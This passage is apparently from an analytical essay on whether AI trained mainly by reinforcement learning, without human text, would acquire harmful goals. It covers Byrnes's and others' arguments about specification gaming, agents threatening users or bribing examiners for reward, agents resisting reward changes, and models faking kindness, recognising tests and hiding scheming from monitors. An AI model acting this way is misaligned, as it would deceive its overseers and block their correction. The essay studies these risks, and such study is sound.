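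The reply also establishes less than the prior-based objection is meant to, because it removes a reason to expect alien goals without giving a reason to expect kind ones. In addition, the most natural way to extend the examples was the one the researchers wanted, whereas CoinRun had at least two natural extensions and the agents mostly learned the wrong one. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would have no economic value. That argument is good for tasks where developers can check the results, but weaker for situations that neither the training nor the tests included.

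They propose predicting an AI's goals from the behavior in its training data, and they apply this to RL too. A language model's data includes many examples of people keeping promises. An agent trained from scratch learns from its own successful attempts, so its data contains whatever behavior the reward has selected. Their method therefore gives much less reassurance about an agent trained without human text.

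### Which count to use

The opening essay in a 2026 online exchange about how to count goals used a puzzle by Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the whole disk. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone describes how the chord is chosen, and the writer thinks the same is true of a random goal.

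In CoinRun, the number of candidate goals depends on how we count them. The coin may be one of hundreds if we count every place an agent could try to reach, but it is one of perhaps three, along with the wall and the rightward direction, if we count only what every training level had at its end. We could not predict from either count that the critic would value the wall while the actor ran past it.

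A commenter replied that how we count possible goals makes little difference here, because friendly goals will be a tiny share of the total unless the count includes very specific information about people. The writer answered that among all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Judging by that count, we would expect intelligent animals not to have legs, but natural selection favors legs because they are useful.

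Both have a point. Caring about people is a specific goal, and it would be surprising if it appeared without a cause. But we can't learn from a count whether training supplies one. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the writer accepts that counting gives some evidence, but says we should give it less weight the less the count reflects how developers train these systems.

The commenter made up figures for illustration, putting the odds that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999, then guessing about 20% for one built from a pretrained model and 50% after post-training. On this view, nearly all the improvement comes from pretraining on human text, and RL from scratch would have to get that improvement from the reward and the environment instead.

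### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Their proposal doesn't require agents to start as random networks. AlphaProof, one of their examples, was trained on about 100,000 human proofs before it generated 100 million of its own. But the more experience outweighs human data, the more an agent's goals will depend on its rewards.

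Silver and Sutton want those rewards to be grounded, meaning that they measure an action's results. A person's report of how a cake tasted is grounded, but an expert who rates the recipe before anyone bakes it is only guessing. Other grounded signals include exam results, heart rate, profit and carbon dioxide levels.

No single signal would make an agent do what its users want, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second network that chooses and combines signals for each user. If someone asks for help getting fit, a simple version might compute

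reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps taken

The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the weights would be adjusted in response. The agent would learn from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would keep the reward based on the right ones. If an agent were making too many paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward would change before the agent used up the planet's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

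Steven Byrnes agrees with much of their forecast but thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points first to specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored well by spinning in circles instead of completing the course. In specification gaming, the reward itself scores some behavior wrongly, whereas the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a good reward.

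An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise all day. An agent rewarded for a good Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner. Adding user feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could threaten the user into giving good feedback.

Byrnes reads the proposal as a small learning system that adjusts the weights on perhaps 100 signals, though he admits he may have misunderstood it. He calls the set of possible weightings a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help if every one is dangerous when a very capable agent maximizes it.

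That conclusion depends on how capable the agent is. Adjusting the weights would work well with a weak agent, and engineers already improve RL systems this way. They train an agent, notice that it does something silly, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent can foresee the correction, because an agent that wants steps has a reason to prevent anyone from making it want sleep. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that the agent will let people change its reward, but they don't explain why it would.

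Byrnes accepts that limiting rewards to the next hour would reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. A reader asked whether developers would have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable agents. Byrnes replied that o3's dishonesty was probably a minor fault that companies would soon correct by ordinary means. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack the following year suggests he was too optimistic about this.

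### Ruthless by default

In July 2026, Byrnes argued more generally that AI systems that choose actions by RL, or by searching through plans, will tend to be callous once they are capable enough. Programmers have to write the reward in code, and good algorithms find whatever scores well under that code, whether or not the programmers intended it. He gives the example of a program evolved to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It learned to place its moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a win.

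That was harmless because the program knew nothing beyond the board, and people had time to fix the flaw. An agent that could carry out inventive plans in the real world would also discover Bostrom's subgoals, such as gathering resources and preserving itself. Nobody knows how to write a real-world reward that would be safe for such an agent to maximize. Byrnes exempts today's language models, which he thinks still rely mostly on imitation.

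One objection is that trained agents don't literally maximize reward. In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a researcher blames the idea that they do for thousands of hours wasted on proving theorems about power-seeking. The objection is right about CoinRun, where the agent ran past its reward.

Byrnes accepts that agents won't maximize reward perfectly, but thinks this makes little difference. He argues that an agent is ruthless because it lacks any concern for people, and it can lack that whatever else it wants. An agent that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. And if an agent had no long-term goals, developers would keep working until it had some, since they are trying to build agents that can carry out difficult projects.

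An agent might also be nice by chance early in training, earn reward for it and become nicer. Byrnes doubts this, because a reward for making a supervisor smile fits the goal "make the supervisor smile" better than "be kind". The smile is easier to detect, comes closer in time to the reward and matches it more exactly. Langosco's agents give this some support, since they learned easy substitutes that closely tracked reward. But those games had nobody to be kind to, so they didn't test whether concern for others could ever be the easier goal to learn. Byrnes's argument is stronger against kindness appearing by luck than against designers finding an environment that favors it.

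### People as a case of reinforcement learning

People are the hardest case for Byrnes to explain. He believes the human brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and planning, with innate drives as its reward function, yet most people care about others.

People also show that learned goals can overrule reward. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may refuse to try it because they don't want to become an addict, even though the drug would be intensely rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. We usually admire people for doing this, but an agent that rewrites its reward function becomes hard to predict for the programmer who wrote the original.

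Byrnes attributes human kindness to the human reward function. Along with hunger and pain, it includes social drives that make friendship, admiration and following norms rewarding for their own sake. These drives seem to respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens. For example, many people would get little pleasure from praise they had won by fraud, whereas a reward that counted smiling faces would be the same for fraud as for honest work. Nobody can yet write these drives as code, but Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, partly because some people are both very capable and good.

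Evolution found the human reward function by trying an enormous number of brains. Byrnes cites an estimate that this took as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times, so developers can't simply repeat the search. They can test a few settings of a reward function they've designed, but that helps only if some version of it would produce a kind agent.

One of his readers concluded instead that people learn mostly by imitation, and that RL alone can't make an agent care about the world beyond its own rewards. The reader thinks such care has to come from the agent's built-in makeup or from others it copies. If this is right, people are poor evidence that RL from scratch can produce kindness, because children grow up with other people to imitate.

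Byrnes replies that people imitate because they want to, so imitation is itself a product of the reward. He can point to sociopaths, who grow up among the same people and hear the same moral lessons as everyone else. On his account, attempts to teach them empathy have sometimes only taught them to fake it better. This is some evidence that human examples don't make an RL learner kind if its reward gives it no reason to care. It doesn't show how much those examples matter for everyone else, whose social drives may need years among other people to develop into kindness.

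## Whether more capable AI will need to leave human text behind

RL from scratch removes the human-text prior, but the leading AI systems of late 2026 are still language models. How much the human-text objection matters in practice therefore depends on what developers build next. If they can build the most powerful systems by improving language models, the objection will still apply, at least in part, to the systems people worry about most. Steven Byrnes thinks the human influence will fade whether or not language models become that powerful.

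### Byrnes's two-part argument

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) asks how an AI could do something very hard, such as running an innovative company for years without help. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must be finding the right ones. He thinks that in practice either the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Imitation doesn't produce ruthlessness by default, because most people aren't ruthless, but he thinks search does.

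He then applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI that can figure things out much better than people in nearly every field:

1. Language models may keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. In that case they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build superintelligence with a different method that relies on search.
2. Or someone may find a way to get language models far beyond human knowledge. That would require the full power of search, which would dilute the influence of human text.

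Byrnes expects the first outcome, but he thinks AI will be ruthless either way unless someone solves the technical problem of preventing it.

Byrnes illustrates his standard by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would meet it if they made the kind of progress people made between 30,000 BC and today. The models would need somewhere to keep their discoveries. Byrnes doubts that whole new sciences could fit usefully into the text a model reads as it works, so training would have to keep changing the models' weights.

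There would also have to be a way to choose which new ideas to train on. If the models kept every idea they judged correct, mistakes would accumulate. For example, if 1% of accepted ideas were wrong and each later idea depended on 100 earlier ones, only about 37% of the later ideas would depend entirely on correct ones. Byrnes concludes that the box needs some test of success, which amounts to an objective. Over the centuries, ideas selected by that test would come to make up nearly all of the training data, and the influence of pretraining would fade.

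One reader asked why imitation and search should be the only options. Byrnes answered that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This reply is weak because he expects superintelligence to come from an algorithm nobody has discovered yet. Another reader pointed out that people learn a great deal just from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. That seems right, although an agent still needs some goal to decide which surprises to look for.

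### New mathematics from language models

The first part of the argument depends on a limit to what language models can discover. In a discussion under his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes testing this limit by training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read and asking it to take the subject further. He predicts that the model would fail.

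Byrnes's reason is that a language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones before. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Byrnes thinks the chain of new concepts is too long for one pass through the layers. He doesn't think taking notes would help, because the model's weights would stay the same and its notes would be as hard for it to follow as the textbook. A person would learn while reading and find the same page easier a month later.

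A reader replied that notes carry the conclusions of a model's last layers back to its first, and that RL could teach the model to write explanations suited to itself and to notice when it hasn't understood something. The reader also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as reinventing linear algebra, because the relevant fields are already well developed. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

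The mathematical results of 2026 are the best substitute so far. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved on the result within weeks. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how a 23-year-old with no advanced training got ChatGPT to prove another conjecture by a method no human had thought of. Experts believe the method may have further uses.

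Byrnes responded to the results known by July, mainly the unit-distance result, in comments under his *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He says mathematicians who study such a proof learn something new the way someone learns a stranger's name. Those with the right background can quickly fit the solution into concepts they already have, and the rest can get that background from textbooks written by people. A teenager needs years to understand the most advanced number theory, because she has to acquire the concepts themselves. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which went past centuries of accumulated ideas about chess and Go in training runs of about 72 hours.

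Larger results came after that reply. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is roughly 100 years of nonstop work for a single agent. This resembles a small version of the sealed box, except that people chose the problem and the agents started with knowledge of human mathematics. How much of the method the agents invented is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians had considered the most important open problem in mathematics.

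These proofs show that language models can do more than repeat what people have written. Byrnes never thought otherwise, and says that the models capture deep knowledge. The proofs don't yet refute his narrower claim, that the models can't build up whole new fields of concepts one on top of another. But if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a small step within human concepts, it's hard to test that claim with any single theorem. The linear algebra experiment would be a fairer test, and so would a body of AI-made mathematics that took experts years to learn.

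Byrnes's answer also helps the human-text objection. If language models can solve problems this hard with concepts that people already have, those concepts can solve more than most people expected, and developers have less reason to abandon them. An AI that could never fill the sealed box might still do most of the world's scientific and office work. The objection would then apply to very powerful systems even if Byrnes were right about the ultimate limit.

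But imitation alone probably didn't produce these results. Byrnes observes that language models do best where they have both human examples to learn from and answers a computer can check, and mathematics has plenty of both. The proofs may therefore be early signs of his second outcome, in which language models gain power through search. Mathematics is a mild case, however, because a proof checker rejects a false proof no matter how persuasive it is, so a model gains nothing from deceit. A model trained to win contracts or run a company could gain a lot from deceit.

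Before the largest results, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature he was puzzled that AI systems weren't already making big discoveries, since they knew so much mathematics and never got tired. He said it was unclear whether people had some "secret sauce" that made them uniquely creative. Byrnes thinks they do, and that the secret sauce is the learning algorithm of the brain's cortex.

### Whether a goal-seeker can stay human

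The second part of the argument is that a language model would lose its human character if it used enough search. Most people pursue long and difficult goals without being ruthless, and Byrnes attributes this to their innate social drives. But a language model might have learned something similar to those drives from human text, and several of his readers think it could keep what it learned.

One reader expects developers to train models with the character of very good scientists or entrepreneurs, who work hard towards ambitious goals and refuse to do dangerous things, and puts the chance that this character survives further learning at more than 50%. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and an AI might do the same. Developers could also keep mixing character training into whatever else the model learns, so that its share of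 the training never falls to zero.

Whether mixing character training into RL preserves a kind character depends on the relative strength of the two. In an invented example, a kind character starts out 1,000 times as likely as a ruthless one, and each round of RL multiplies the odds of the ruthless one by 1.2. If the character training in each round divides those odds by 1.25, the kind character becomes steadily more likely. If it divides them by only 1.1, the kind character loses its advantage after about 80 rounds, even though every round included character training.

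Byrnes mainly objects that nobody has described the learning process in enough detail. He complains that people who work on language models tend to assume open-ended learning will be solved somehow, without saying where the training data would come from. His challenge is fair, but he has no measurement of how quickly an objective overwhelms a character.

Another reader argued that pretending to care about people is a poor strategy, because keeping up two stories takes effort and someone who exploited friends whenever they could get away with it would eventually be found out. The reader added that developers can watch an AI much more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories apart is easy, since anyone can discuss the plot of a television show and then its actors, and that lying is tiring mostly because it makes decent people feel bad. He also expects a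 capable AI to recognize when it is being tested. If researchers did detect scheming inside a model, he argued, training a replacement in the same way would give the same result, and penalizing the detected thoughts would teach the model to hide them.

He also argues that a clever enough ruthless agent can copy anything useful a kind one does. If honesty brings more reward than lying, the ruthless agent will be honest as long as that holds. So he thinks selection for good behavior is at best neutral between the two, and more likely favors the ruthless one. Neutral selection would be fairly reassuring for a language model, though not for an agent trained from scratch, because a language model starts with odds set by human text, and equal rewards wouldn't change them. The disagreement is then about how often training gives the ruthless character a chance to get more reward.

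Byrnes says some results would at least confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a randomly initialized model using only RL with automatic checks, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RL made a model's written reasoning unrecognizable in any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. The second result would bear directly on the human-text objection because it would suggest that an AI can keep a human character after it stops thinking in human ways.

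### No example to extrapolate from

Even if the character survives, it may not know what to do with far greater abilities. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026) assumes the persona selection account is roughly right but argues that it fails for superintelligence.

Suppose a robot controlled by Claude wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly persona may never think of kicking the baby aside, or may think of it and reject it. Both responses depend on concepts that human text covers thoroughly. A superintelligence would also face decisions involving concepts that no person has ever had. Bostock uses nonsense words to illustrate this, asking what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". Human text contains no benevolent superintelligence whose answer the model could copy, so the model would have to extrapolate.

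People would also have to extrapolate if they became vastly more intelligent, but Bostock expects them to do it differently. They would revise their values gradually as they learned and reflected, whereas the model would develop by solving huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems. Bostock compares the two processes to a paintball and an arrow that two people fire at the same wall in the dark. The arrow probably won't hit the splash of paint, and because Bostock thinks human values are complicated, even a near miss could leave out much of what people care about.

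Fiction includes kind superintelligences, but their writers had only human wisdom. More such stories might make a benevolent character more likely, but they wouldn't supply correct answers to questions that neither people nor current models can understand.

One reader replied that people don't have a kind superintelligence to learn from either. Selecting embryos for intelligence might be fairly safe but could raise intelligence only so much, and directly enhancing brains might damage people's values much as RL could damage a model's. Bostock compares a definite training method with an unspecified ideal. The reply makes that comparison less one-sided, but it doesn't show that the training method is any safer.

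A second reader doubted that the model would ever suddenly notice it had become superintelligent and have to guess how such a being behaves, because developers alternate between training for ability and training for character. The reader expected the model's motives to mostly carry over from one stage to the next, and thought the danger was a persona that had been resentful or insincere all along and acted on it once it had enough power. I find this convincing about motives that apply to familiar situations. A model that has kept promises through every stage of training has no obvious reason to stop when it gets better at physics. But this doesn't resolve Bostock's question about unfamiliar concepts, because the model would still have to work out how its existing motives apply to them.

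Developers could also avoid the problem by first building AI safety researchers of about human ability, whose characters are well represented in human text, and letting them work out how to make superintelligence safe. This is probably the best of the replies, since it relies on human text only for the kinds of character that the text contains. But it requires companies to act on what these researchers tell them. Bostock expects a company to retrain any model that refused to help build its successor, and thinks RL will strengthen the drive to write code for the developer more reliably than any other.

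### What keeps developers using human text

Human text is easy to obtain for how much it teaches, and it covers nearly everything people have thought worth writing down. A developer who stopped using it would have to build environments in which an agent could rediscover medicine, law and accounting. Customers also want systems that understand instructions and can work with their staff. An agent that learned without human examples may work badly with others, as DORA did in the board game Diplomacy.

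The supply of human text is limited, though. One of Byrnes's readers expects a shortage of data to become a bigger constraint than computing power within two to four years, which would push companies towards RL and synthetic data. Another objects to comparing human writing to a fossil fuel and thinks it is more like a crop, since people keep producing more. But the amount people write in a year is small compared with what already exists.

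RL can also save human effort even where it wastes computing power. Writing a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem takes much less work than writing out every step of a solution. Some researchers also hope to build AI that exceeds human knowledge, and they think imitating humans will hold it back. David Silver and Richard Sutton made that case in 2025, and both have since joined or founded companies to pursue it.

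### How soon a new method might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) addresses people who feel safe because they think human-level AI needs a new paradigm. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about that long again. Language models have been built on the transformer, a network design, since 2017, so he expects an advance of similar size in about nine years. He expects one as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, in about sixteen years.

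A standard form of the rule gives his other figures as well. If a paradigm has lasted t years, the chance that its successor arrives within the next y years is

y / (t + y)

With t = 9, the probability is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. With t = 16, it reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should allow a 25% chance of the necessary advance within three to five years.

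The rule is crude because it uses only the age of the current method. Alexander considers whether the easy discoveries have already been made, and answers that the number of researchers has grown enormously and that AI may soon speed them up. He also points out that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the computers.

However, his figures are not estimates of how soon developers will abandon human text. The transformer was a new paradigm, and it led developers to use far more human text. The next paradigm might do the same. A company could leave most human text behind without a new paradigm, by doing much more RL. Alexander also argues that the leading companies have no need to gamble on something else while language models keep improving with scale, which favors continuity. If progress stalls, he expects a few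 months of confusion while they try proposals they already have.

Byrnes describes a more abrupt change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guesses that a brain-like algorithm will arrive in 5 to 25 years and could learn from scratch on something like a single gaming computer. If so, the low cost of human text would stop mattering, and no large company would have to approve the change. He bases this on the human brain, which learns without a data center. Some object that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now. He replied that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It has since been solved with help from AI that had learned from human text, whereas Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a useful tool in finding the next paradigm.

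### Companies that are trying

Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver runs in London, is the clearest attempt to do without human text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. It was Europe's largest seed round ever. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its computing power, as Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. By September it had hired six senior people, including four of Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind. If the company succeeds, it will come close to running the experiment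 Byrnes discusses, and he says a benign result would definitely confuse him.

AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's company, raised its $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Singapore EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* says AMI's models will learn mainly from visual data. This data can show a lot of human behavior, but an agent's goals would still come from its score. heise online's *World model instead of LLM* reports that AMI's chief executive thinks commercial use could be years away.

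Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company in July (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his former student Khurram Javed now run Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture.

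These are serious projects with well-known leaders, but they are small compared with the language-model companies. Byrnes cites a figure of $10 to 15 billion a year for each of those companies' spending on data, broadly defined to include RL environments. Ineffable and AMI together have raised at most about a fifth of that. We can infer little from this difference in money if a new method needs as little computing power as Byrnes thinks, but a lot if it needs as much as language models do.

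### Combining the possibilities

Someone who finds the human-text objection persuasive still has to allow for a change of method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the most capable systems will come from a method that makes little use of human text. Suppose also that the risk of seriously harmful goals is 40% after such a shift and 5% without one. All of these numbers are invented. The overall risk is

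0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.035 = 15.5%

About three quarters of this comes from the shift, although the shift probably won't happen. The table changes one number at a time.

| Chance of a shift | Risk after a shift | Risk without one | Overall risk | Share due to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 5% | 15.5% | 77% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 47% |
| 30% | 20% | 5% | 9.5% | 63% |
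| 30% | 40% | 15% | 22.5% | 53% |

With the original risks of 40% after a shift and 5% without one, the shift accounts for more than half of the total risk whenever its chance is above one in nine. At a 30% chance, the total risk is 15.5%. Making language models perfectly safe would remove only 3.5 percentage points of that, while halving the risk after a shift would remove 6.

Most of the disputes are about particular numbers in the table. Alexander's estimate bears on the first column, although a new paradigm might still use human text. Byrnes would put both the chance of a shift and the risk after it much higher. The human-text objection is an argument for the 5%. The last row shows what happens if heavier RL weakens the human influence even if developers never change their basic method.
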